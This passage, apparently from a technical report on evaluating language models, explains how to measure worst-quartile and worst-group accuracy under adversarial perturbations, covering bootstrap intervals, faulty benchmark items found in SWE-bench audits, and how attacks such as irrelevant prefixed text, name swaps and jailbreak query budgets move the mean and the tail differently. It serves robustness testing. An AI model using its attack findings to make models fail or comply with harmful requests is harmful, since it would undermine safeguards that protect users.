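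| Model | True bottom-quartile accuracy | Ranked and scored on the same ten answers | Same, corrected for the noise floor | Ranked on five answers, scored on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 59% | 75% | 73% |
| B | 35% | 32% | 48% | 35% |

Correcting for the floor works for A, where luck is the only source of variation, but it makes B look 13 points better than it is. The split-sample score is nearly exact for B. It is slightly too high for D because five answers are too few to tell a 70% item from a 90% one, so some of the stronger items end up in the tail.

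On average, sorting and scoring the same answers overstates the loss in the tail, while the split-sample method either understates it or gets it right. Reporting both gives a useful range. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the range is a loss of 29.0 to 36.8 points. Subtracting the floor gives 26.2, which is below that range. Across the paper's eight models and four tests, subtracting the floor gave a smaller loss than the split-sample method in 31 of 32 cases, which suggests that it usually overcorrects.

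Split halves can also show whether the same items would appear in the tail again. The paper calculated each question's change in accuracy separately from the two halves and correlated the results. The correlation was 0.89 for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA but 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A developer could reasonably start work on the first model's list of damaged questions. The second model's list would look quite different after a rerun. (Each half has only half the data, so these figures understate the reliability of the full set. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), raises them to 0.94 and 0.36.)

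For worst-group accuracy, the evaluator should split the items instead of the answers, choose the worst group using one half, and score that group on the other. Splitting only the answers would remove the effect of chance in the model's responses but not in which items the group contains. Halving a group of 50 leaves 25 items and a standard error of about eight points, so writing new items for the suspected worst group is often better.

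### When the quarter comes from clean scores

Selecting items by their clean scores can make an attack that has no effect appear to raise accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tries Model A ten times on each unaltered item, picks the quarter with the lowest scores, and then applies such an attack. Accuracy on that quarter will be about 64% without the attack and about 80% with it, an apparent gain of 16 points. On the quarter with the highest clean scores, accuracy will appear to fall from 94% to 80%.

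These two results reflect *regression to the mean*, which happens because items picked for extreme results were partly lucky or unlucky, and that luck does not carry over to the next measurement. They could easily be mistaken for evidence that the attack harms easy questions and spares hard ones.

Attacking only the items that a model first answered correctly creates a similar error. With one clean attempt per item, Model A gets 80% of the items right. If the evaluator asks A those correctly answered items again, unchanged, A will fail 20% of them, which would count as an attack success rate of 20%. A model that always gives the same answer avoids this problem, but most chatbots vary their answers.

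To avoid this, the evaluator collects two batches of clean answers, uses the first to select the items, and compares the second with the attacked answers. In the example, the second batch and the attacked answers would both average 80%, so the useless attack would show no effect.

### Intervals and sample size

Even an unbiased tail score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. An evaluator can measure this uncertainty with the *bootstrap*, which draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then recomputes the score. After a thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of scores is a 95% confidence interval.

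When the evaluator resamples items, each item drawn must keep all of its variants and attempts, because ten attempts at one item carry less information than one attempt at each of ten items. Suppose a model always answers each of 200 items the same way and gets 80% of them right. Treating ten attempts at each item as 2,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, when the correct figure is 2.8. Each repetition also needs to rank its items again, since a different set of items would have a different worst quarter. If the evaluator is comparing two models, each repetition should use the same draw of items for both.

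The intervals around tail scores are wide because the tails contain few questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* tested 500 MMLU-Pro questions, so its 10% tail contained 50. GPT-5.4 lost 36.8 points there, with an interval of 28.8 to 44.8. On GPQA, which had 190 questions and 19 in the tail, the interval for Mistral-Large-3 was 49.1 to 79.1.

Resampling items does not remove the bias from chance selection, because the tail is selected in the same way each time. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the interval around the uncorrected loss was 14.8 to 26.6 points, which excludes the split-sample estimate of 12.0. An evaluator needs to resample items to get an interval around the split-sample score instead, which here is 5.8 to 18.4 points.

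Safety tests are often too small for a precise tail score. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use subsets of 40 or 50. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. For a group of about 38 prompts, a quarter of that set, the interval would be roughly twice as wide. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably greater, because models' answers vary and real requests differ from those in the test.

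### Pooling results from related prompts

When prompts resemble each other, an evaluator can combine their results to get steadier estimates. Suppose a model answers four near-identical prompts ten times each and gets 3, 5, 6 and 6 right. Their shared success rate is probably about 50% (20 of 40), and the 30% on the first prompt is probably bad luck.

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues automate this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025). Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups prompts whose numbers are close, and assumes that all prompts in a group share one success rate. The number of groups is unknown, so the method tries many possibilities and gives more weight to those that better explain the results. It then averages the groups' success rates, counting each group equally.

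The study tested this method on four sets of adversarial prompts and two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. It reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, a test with 150 prompts would have only as much information as about 27 independent ones. When a test contains many near-duplicates, the bootstrap should draw whole clusters instead of single items.

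Grouping similar prompts before averaging can change which model appears more vulnerable. For attacks that use terminal control codes, the ordinary averages gave success rates of 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. The rates were 26% and 24% with automatic clusters, and 20% and 23% with clusters based on human labels, which reversed the order. Part of the change comes from counting a cluster of two prompts as heavily as a cluster of twenty.

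Llewellyn and colleagues estimate averages rather than tails, and their method poses a particular risk for tail scores. If one wording in a cluster really does make the model fail while its neighbours do not, pooling will hide it. They suggest allowing success rates to differ within clusters, which would reduce the problem. Until that is done, pooling is safer for estimating the accuracy of small groups than for deciding which single items belong in the worst quarter.

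### Spending a limited budget on the tail

Ten attempts at an item that the model always gets right do almost nothing to improve the estimate of a tail score. An evaluator with 1,000 items and a budget of 10,000 attempts could start with a pilot of four attempts per item. Of the remaining 6,000 attempts, 4,800 could go to the 400 lowest-scoring items, twelve each, and the other 600 items could get two each, in case the model got some of them right by luck in the pilot. The evaluator could then rank the 400 candidates on ten answers each and score them on six fresh ones, whereas an even split of the budget would allow only five answers per item for ranking and five for scoring.

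*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* develops this idea for workflows with several steps, such as one in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and revises it. Here the tail is the worst fraction of complete runs. The method applies when the evaluator can sample each step separately. The evaluator first uses a pilot to estimate how much the random variation at each step affects the tail score, then divides the remaining samples in proportion, so a step with three times the influence of another gets three times as many samples. If only one of ten equally common steps affects the tail, the best allocation would have a tenth of the squared error of an even allocation.

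A small pilot may miss a rare, serious failure, and the method would then take too few samples from the step that causes it. To guard against this, the paper averages the tail-based shares with shares based on how often the workflow reaches each step. With a large enough budget, this at most doubles the squared error compared with the best possible allocation. The safeguarded version needed two to ten times fewer samples than uniform sampling on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports. On simple simulated tasks, the basic version needed two to four times fewer samples than an evaluation using complete runs. When failures are so rare that the tail score depends only on the mean, the evaluator can allocate the budget to estimate the mean.

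When weak items get extra attempts, the evaluator should calculate each item's success rate first and then average the rates. In the example with 1,000 items, pooling all 10,000 attempts would overcount the weak items and distort the mean.

When an evaluator samples from a huge number of possible inputs, the equivalent correction is *importance weighting*. Each result gets a weight equal to the input's normal probability divided by its probability under the evaluator's sampling. Suppose a model fails half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, so its failure rate is 1%. An evaluator who suspects that 2% draws 100 of 200 inputs from it and finds about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is 50 × 0.04 / 200 = 1%. The standard error is about 0.12 points, which ordinary sampling would need about 6,600 inputs to match.

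*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the inputs on which a model is weak. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in their names and numbers. The algorithm starts with random versions, records which values appear in the failures, samples those values more often and repeats. It also keeps sampling some versions at random, so that no single result can get an enormous weight.

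The search works because the failures were highly concentrated. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template involved the fraction 2/7. The method's largest gain over uniform sampling was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, where it reached the same precision with 156 times fewer answers. Other gains were much smaller. For one model and template, the reduction factor rose from 3.7 with a majority vote of four attempts to 16.4 with a vote of sixteen, because voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones.

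These savings may not carry over to jailbreaks, because the templates had a few slots with known options, the models were small, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures to measure. The method also estimates the overall failure rate, not a tail average. For tail scores, it is mainly useful for suggesting new groups, such as "problems containing 2/7", which the evaluator can then test on fresh items.

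### Faulty items collect at the bottom

Repeated attempts reduce the effect of bad luck on the score, but they don't correct for a faulty item, which the model fails every time. A success rate of zero over dozens of attempts on such an item looks like strong evidence of a weakness in the model.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from Python projects. A model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems (27.6%) that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Low-scoring items in any benchmark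 can have the same fault, though this benchmark was not adversarial, since nobody had altered its problems to make models fail.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

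Suppose a model solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones. Its mean accuracy would be 83.6%, but its bottom-quartile accuracy would be only 34%, because 82 of the 125 problems in the worst quarter would be faulty. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the test's problems had errors, which would be 25 to 50 problems. OpenAI found more than that in the hardest 138 alone. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

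A model that has seen the answers can also pass faulty items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the software version that introduced it. A better score on the worst quarter may therefore come from memorised solutions, and a model passing an item doesn't prove that the item is sound.

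OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that accept incomplete solutions. This was the fault chosen most often by human reviewers for 9.4% of the tasks, and by software agents for 4.1%. Success rates on these tasks are inflated, so an audit that looks only at failures may miss them.

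Grading mistakes have a similar effect on the tail. If a model is always right but the judge wrongly rejects 2% of its answers, mean accuracy is 98%. If those rejections affect fewer than a quarter of the items, they all count in the worst quarter, and bottom-quartile accuracy is 92%. Beyer and colleagues point out that safety researchers often don't check automated judges by hand, and that the judges can be biased for or against particular models and attacks.

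A broken attack makes a model look safer than it is. In one of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, mishandling an invisible space character reduced an attack's success rate by 28%. Before trusting a high score, the evaluator should run the attack on a model known to be vulnerable to it.

### Auditing the tail by hand

An audit should cover the lowest-scoring quarter of items for every model in the comparison. If reviewers read only one model's failures, most of the corrections will benefit only that model. They should also read a random sample of the other items, mixed in so that they don't know which items scored badly. This shows whether faults are more common in the tail and can catch lenient grading.

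*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* describes a broader manual check, which covered every question that at least one model got wrong. The check could still miss questions where every model's answer matched an incorrect answer key.

Reviewers should judge the question, the answer key and the grading rule before they see any explanation of why a model failed. The five engineers who reviewed each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro worked in this order. Software can first shorten the list of tasks to review. In that audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and agents then ran the tests and inspected the code. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be, so relying on software alone is risky.

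What to do with an item depends on the fault:

| What the reviewers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The answer key is wrong | Correct it and rescore the existing answers |
| The grader rejects valid answers or accepts wrong ones | Fix the grading rule and regrade the whole test |
| The question contradicts itself, lacks information or has several defensible answers | Remove it for every model |
| Only the attacked version is faulty, for example because a paraphrase dropped a fact | Remove that variant for every model and keep the item |
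| The question is clear and the key is right | Keep it, however many models fail |

Reviewers should remove an item only if they can name a defect that anyone could find without looking at the scores. If every model fails an item, that is a reason to read it but not to delete it. One question in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* describes a person stirring coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. Most of the models tested, which dated from January 2025 or earlier, answered incorrectly. The question is clear, so the failure is real. Reading the failures also showed that several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first one over 85% of the time.

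Some items will remain in dispute. The evaluator can report the score with and without them. If the ranking of the models changes, the test can't show which model is better.

After the corrections, the evaluator has to rank the items again. If reviewers remove 60 of the bottom 250 items in a test of 1,000, the new worst quarter has 235 items, 45 of which were not in the old one. Reviewers need to read those 45 as well, or the new score will depend partly on items nobody has checked.

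## How an attack moves the mean and the tail differently

An attack can ruin a model's answers to some questions while leaving its mean accuracy almost unchanged. It can also lower the mean by fifteen points without changing bottom-quartile accuracy. The outcome depends on which answers the attack makes worse and whether it improves others.

### The arithmetic linking the two scores

Mean accuracy is one quarter of bottom-quartile accuracy plus three quarters of the accuracy on the other items. This is true with and without the attack, so:

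change in mean = ¼ × (change in bottom-quartile accuracy) + ¾ × (change in accuracy on the rest)

If the worst quarter loses 30 points and the rest gains 10, the mean doesn't change (−7.5 + 7.5 = 0). If the rest doesn't change, the same 30-point loss lowers the mean by 7.5 points. This arithmetic holds whether the evaluator keeps the same quarter of items or sorts them again after the attack, as long as "the rest" always means the remaining items.

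If an attack lowers accuracy by 40 points on a labelled group that makes up 5% of the items, that loss lowers the mean by only 2 points, which a reader could easily mistake for sampling error.

Accuracy on the other three quarters cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far accuracy on the worst quarter can fall without lowering the mean. If accuracy on the other three quarters was 95% before the attack, it can rise by at most 5 points, so the worst quarter can lose at most 15. If it was 80%, the worst quarter could lose up to 60.

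### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other 20 wrong. After someone adds a distracting sentence to every question, the model fails five questions it used to get right and, by luck, gets five of the original 20 failures right. Mean accuracy is still 80%. Bottom-quartile accuracy is still 20%, because when the questions are re-ranked by accuracy, the lowest 25 again contain 20 failures and five successes. Worst-tail degradation, which averages the drop in accuracy on the individual questions that dropped most, is 100 points over the most damaged 5% and 20 points over the most damaged quarter.

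Bottom-quartile accuracy can stay the same despite this damage because it depends only on the list of success rates, not on which item has which rate. The model is as good as before for a buyer who expects an even mix of questions, but much worse for a hospital that approved it after checking the five questions whose success rates fell. Worst-group accuracy would fall if those five questions belonged to the weakest group and the five whose rates rose did not.

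A user's hints can raise or lower a model's accuracy. In *Check My Work?* (2025), simulated students mentioned an answer while asking a model for help. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose by up to 14.7 points when the student's answer was right and fell by up to 15 points when it was wrong. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong hints would show almost no change in the mean. An attacker would give only wrong hints, which would cause the full drop of up to 15 points.

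Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. SycEval, a test that *PARROT* (2025) describes, does this for models that change their answers when a user argues with them. More answers changed from wrong to right than the reverse, so a net score would make the arguing look beneficial and hide the correct answers that became wrong.

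A *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes, is not enough for this purpose. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that one kind of prompt alteration changed about 19.5% of the answers of both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano, but lowered mean accuracy by 6 points for Qwen and 8 for GPT-4.1-nano. The paper infers that GPT-4.1-nano lost more correct answers, while Qwen more often swapped one wrong answer for another. That may be right, but these figures don't establish it. Qwen's flip rate of 19.5% and loss of 6 points are consistent with 6% of answers going from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, or with almost 13% going from right to wrong and almost 7% from wrong to right.

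### Where the damage lands

Qwen's 6-point loss came almost entirely from one of the three sets of health questions in that study. Accuracy on questions about vaccines fell from 73% to 54%, while the other two sets went from 63% to 65% and from 44% to 43%. If each set is a group, worst-group accuracy fell by only one point, because the attack mainly lowered accuracy on the strongest group, which still stayed above the weakest. Mistral-7B lost between 10 and 16 points on every set, so its mean accuracy fell by 12 points and its worst-group accuracy by 11.

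When an attack damages only a few items, the tail falls further than the mean. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, and an attack lowers that chance to zero on 50 of them. Mean accuracy falls by 4.5 points, to 85.5%. Bottom-quartile accuracy falls by 18 points, to 72%, because the worst quarter now contains the 50 affected items and 200 unaffected ones. Accuracy on the worst 5% falls by 90 points, to zero, because that group contains only affected items.

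The tail fell four times as far as the mean here because all the damage ended up in the worst quarter. That is the largest possible ratio when an attack makes no item easier. A reader who has only a published mean can therefore bound the drop in the tail. If the mean fell by 2 points and no item became easier, bottom-quartile accuracy fell by at most 8. This bound doesn't apply if some items became easier.

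### A tail with nothing left to lose

If bottom-quartile accuracy is already zero, an attack can lower accuracy only on the other items. For example, a model that fails every item in the worst quarter and gets 80% on the rest has a mean accuracy of 60%. An attack that lowers accuracy on the rest by 20 points reduces the mean to 45% but leaves bottom-quartile accuracy at zero, so it would look harmless in a report that gave only bottom-quartile accuracy.

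The same floor can make a weak model look robust when judged by its mean accuracy. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word, ranging from "please" to strong profanity, to the end of each of 900 questions and required answers of one token (a word or part of one). The strongest profanity lowered accuracy from 24.4% to 15.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 59.1% to 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama-3.2-1B started at 11.1%, so it had few right answers to lose, and none of the added words changed its score significantly. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, so the one-token rule probably caused much of the fragility.

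*The Synthetic Web* provides a more extreme example, using adversarial search results. GPT-5 lost 46.9 points on the hostile web, while OpenAI's o1-mini lost none because it scored 0% on both the ordinary and the hostile web. Instability scores should therefore appear alongside clean accuracy.

### A misleading cue that an attacker reverses

A model that relies on a shortcut, like the background in Waterbirds, keeps a high mean accuracy as long as the shortcut works, but an attacker can reverse the shortcut on every item at once.

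*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment in which certain actors' names appeared mostly in positive film reviews and others mostly in negative ones. A text classifier trained on these reviews averaged 77% on test reviews with their original names. Changing only the names had these effects:

| Review | Name linked to good reviews | Original name | Name linked to bad reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
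| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Suppose a test has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, each review contains one of the linked names, and the name matches the verdict 95% of the time. Mean accuracy is then about 90%. If an attacker swaps the names so that they always contradict the verdict, mean accuracy falls to 44%.

An attack's effect on worst-group accuracy depends on how the groups are defined. With groups defined by both verdict and name, worst-group accuracy is 33.4% before and after the attack, because the attack only moves reviews from high-accuracy groups into low-accuracy ones. The weakness was already visible before the attack. With groups defined by verdict alone, worst-group accuracy falls from 85% to 33%. An unchanged worst-group accuracy can therefore mean either that the attack failed or that the evaluator had already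 found the weakness the attack exploits.

Even when only 1% of the training data contained such a cue, the classifier got every review with a contradictory name wrong. If the cue is equally rare in the test data, a model that gets all of those reviews wrong loses at most one point of mean accuracy, but an attacker can put the name in every review.

### Irrelevant text in front of the question

*The Illusion of Robustness*, by Yanzhe Zhang, Sanmi Koyejo and Diyi Yang (July 2026), provides the most detailed evidence on changes that cancel out. To make added text that could not contain any clue to the answer, the researchers generated 10,000 pseudo-words from random letters, removed any that were common in English, and strung the rest together into ten texts of about 10,000 tokens each. They put each text before a question as a separate message.

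The researchers tested eight models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions with open answers, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting.

For item i, let change(i) be its success rate with the added text, averaged over the ten texts, minus its success rate without any. With N items, the measures are:

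mean change = (sum of all the change(i)) / N

instability = (sum of all the change(i), ignoring minus signs) / N

Worst-tail degradation is the measure described earlier, with the tail set at the worst 10% of items.

Gains and losses cancel in the mean change but add up in the instability. In the earlier eight-item example, where one item improved slightly and four got worse, the mean change was −12.5 points and the instability was 15 points. When the mean change is near zero and the instability is large, the alteration must have helped some items and hurt others.

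The table shows some of the results in percentage points. The researchers corrected the instability and tail figures for sampling noise, so the last column, which is calculated from the mean change and the tail, is approximate.

| Model and test | Accuracy without added text | Mean change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth | Change in the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +1.4 |
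| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 | +11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4.1, HLE | 3.8% | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 |

Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3 points on GPQA overall but 53 points on its most damaged tenth of questions. Twenty thousand characters of nonsense raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's mean by 8.5 points but lowered its score on the most damaged tenth by 21.5 points, so an evaluator who saw only the mean would conclude that the nonsense helped. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that did no reasoning. Its mean moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four tests, and its score on the most damaged tenth never fell by more than 12.2 points.

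Changes in the worst tenth and the rest did not always cancel out. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro became less accurate both in the worst tenth and, on average, outside it. GPT-4.1's small changes on HLE probably reflect its low clean accuracy more than robustness. That accuracy was 3.8%, so even if all its correct answers were in the worst tenth, accuracy there could fall by at most 38 points.

The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that deteriorated most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. A language model labelled 62% of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro as calculation slips made while using the right method. On SimpleQA, nearly all the changes involved false facts.

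The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Two models' worst tenths, of 50 questions each, shared about eight questions, compared with about five expected by chance. Repeated measurements of the same model agreed well, so noise doesn't explain the differences. A list of the questions on which an attack harms GPT-5.4 is therefore nearly useless for predicting where it will harm Mistral-Large-3, and an evaluator has to find the worst-affected questions separately for each model.

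Ambiguous wording did not predict which questions the model's accuracy would change on. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without the added text, but the correlation was weak (0.21) and the changes went in either direction. Repeated attempts without the text can therefore suggest which questions an attack will affect, but not whether accuracy on them will rise or fall.

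Other kinds of irrelevant text, such as random web pages or earlier questions and answers, also caused instability in GPT-5.4. The questions affected by each kind overlapped only partly, with an average correlation between kinds of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. Longer texts generally did more damage and affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08.

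Telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering cut its loss in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA, the loss fell only from 11.8 points to 7.6, perhaps because reasoning helps more with calculation than with recalling facts. Many people use these models with reasoning turned on, so the figures in the table probably overstate the losses they would see.

The paper does not report bottom-quartile accuracy before and after the text was added. Its results show that answers to individual questions became unreliable, but bottom-quartile accuracy could have changed much less, as in the example with 100 questions.

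### What changes when the attack is deliberate

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used random text rather than searching for wording that would make a model fail, and they averaged each item's result over ten texts. An attacker would use the most damaging text, so the losses are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

Deliberate attacks should also produce less cancellation, because an attacker gains nothing from text that corrects a wrong answer. An attacker who can test the attack beforehand will leave alone any question the model already gets wrong. The mean must then fall by at least a quarter as much as bottom-quartile accuracy. A large loss in the tail with a rising mean, like Gemini's on GPQA, is what one would expect from random disturbance rather than a competent attacker.

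An attacker can do much more damage to one part of a test than to the rest. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it took to make models comply with harmful requests. They ran three attacks on ten models, allowed up to ten queries per request, and used a language model to judge the responses. Within a single model, the computation needed for a successful attack varied between categories of harm by a factor of up to about five. They also found that safety training could raise the computation needed overall while leaving some categories disproportionately easy to attack.

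The gap between the mean and the tail depends on how many queries the attacker can make, because some categories take fewer queries to break than others. Suppose one category holds a tenth of the requests and takes two queries per request to break, while every other category takes ten. An attacker with one query per request breaks nothing. With five queries, mean accuracy is 90% and worst-group accuracy is zero. With ten, both are zero. The two scores can agree when an attack is very weak or overwhelming, and they differ most in between. In the experiments, all three attacks succeeded on essentially every HarmBench request within ten queries against the unaligned base version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, so no choice of groups could reveal a difference.

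Research on speech recognition shows a similar pattern with real data. *ACES* (2026) tested attacks that add small disturbances to a recording, and reports both the average rate of wrongly transcribed words and the gap between the accents with the highest and lowest rates. The attack that could alter the recording in any direction caused the highest average error but a smaller gap than attacks restricted to fewer directions, because it harmed speakers of every accent. An attack on accent-related features produced the largest gap, 31.8 points, though an attack using randomly chosen directions came close at 30.9. As the researchers allowed larger disturbances, the gap shrank from 28.1 to 26.2 points under the random attack and grew from 29.9 to 31.0 under the accent attack. Ranking attacks by average error would put the accent attack below the unrestricted one, even though it produces a larger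 gap between accents.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports overall and group accuracy for text toxicity classifiers under attack. One classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, got only 0.09% of the attacked comments right, so accuracy was near zero for every sizable group. Switching off two of the model's attention heads, small components that determine which words influence each other, raised overall accuracy to 56.8%. Across the study's classifiers, accuracy recovered unevenly, and in one of the two datasets it recovered least for comments about physical and mental disability. Some groups in the other dataset had fewer than 30 comments, so their rates are unreliable.

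None of these studies reports the mean and the item-level tail of the same language model before and after a deliberate attack, which is the comparison a chatbot buyer would want. Nobody seems to have published it with enough attempts per item to make the tail meaningful.

### Evidence that the mean and the tail rise together

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) conclude that robustness tends to arrive once a model masters a task, and that measuring and improving it in isolation deserves less effort. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 combinations of paraphrases, worked examples, random noise and sampling settings. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency,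 and consistency rose by 1.05 points for each point of performance. On IMDB film reviews, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the items.

The finding is good news for anyone using a strong model on an easy task, but it is also evidence that failures are concentrated. If a model had the same 96% chance on every item and every attempt, it would be right all 24 times on only 38% of the items. The actual consistency was more than twice as high because the models nearly always got most items right and made their mistakes on the few others. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues noticed that as performance improved, most questions became stable and the inconsistency collected in a long tail.

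When fewer than a quarter of the items have any failures, all the failures fall in the bottom quartile, so the mean determines bottom-quartile accuracy. The two scores therefore rise together on very easy tests, but this is little evidence of how they move for models with more failures.

Models with similar averages can also differ considerably in robustness. In the same experiment, gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of the questions in BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their performance differed by only one point. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 had clean accuracies within 1.5 points of each other, but with irrelevant text added they lost 10.0, 17.6 and 26.2 points, respectively, on their worst tenths. A correlation across six datasets of very different difficulty can be strong even if it is weak among the models a buyer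 is choosing between.

The 24 variations were also mild, since they included noise but no search for failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed commercial models. Romanou and colleagues did, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had higher average accuracy than the open-weight models but lost about as much accuracy when words and spacing were changed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a much larger gap between models on questions written to mislead. Four chatbots answered between 88% and 96% of ordinary questions about recent news correctly. When the questions contained a false premise, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing. The order of the models stayed broadly the same, so clean accuracy gave some indication of which model would do better, but not of how far each would fall.

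Group accuracy often follows the mean as well. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings of a linear relation between worst-group and average accuracy across models. Larger models have generally had better worst-group accuracy, at least among older systems pretrained on large general datasets. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that increasing the size of such models improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but made no significant difference on two sets of celebrity photographs. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger models often did better on the worst group if the training data contained equal numbers of each class. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that larger models recovered better when researchers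 tampered with their reasoning. But its main score counts a problem as robust if at least five of eight continuations are right, so it would miss a fall from eight to five.

Worst-group accuracy can rise without closing the gap with average accuracy. *AGRO* (2022) reports that bigger and better-trained models improved both measures on MultiNLI but left the difference between them unchanged. A model that is more accurate on average can also be less accurate on some individual items. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared a large version of BERT with a very small one on three tests. The large version was 2 to 10 points more accurate on average, but after allowing for randomness in training, it was worse on at least 1% to 4% of the items.

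Much of the disagreement disappears when comparisons between models are separated from changes within one model. Suppose three models have mean accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% and bottom-quartile accuracies of 20%, 45% and 70%. An attack leaves the means unchanged but lowers the bottom-quartile accuracies to 5%, 40% and 60%. The model with the best mean still has the best tail, and the two scores remain almost perfectly correlated. Yet the first model has lost three quarters of its accuracy on its worst questions, with no change in its mean. A buyer can therefore often use the mean to rank very unequal models, but an evaluator studying an attack's effect on one model has to measure its tail before and after the attack.

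## Training for the tail and what it does to the mean

A developer who finds that a model has low accuracy in the tail can try to improve it through training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. Each example has its own loss, and the rule the developer uses to combine these losses into one number largely determines which accuracy score improves.

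### How the objective chooses between models

Suppose 90% of the training examples are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind. Two candidate models have the losses below. The last column assumes that every example has the loss listed for its kind.

| | Common kind | Rare kind | Average over all examples | Worse of the two kinds | Average over the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
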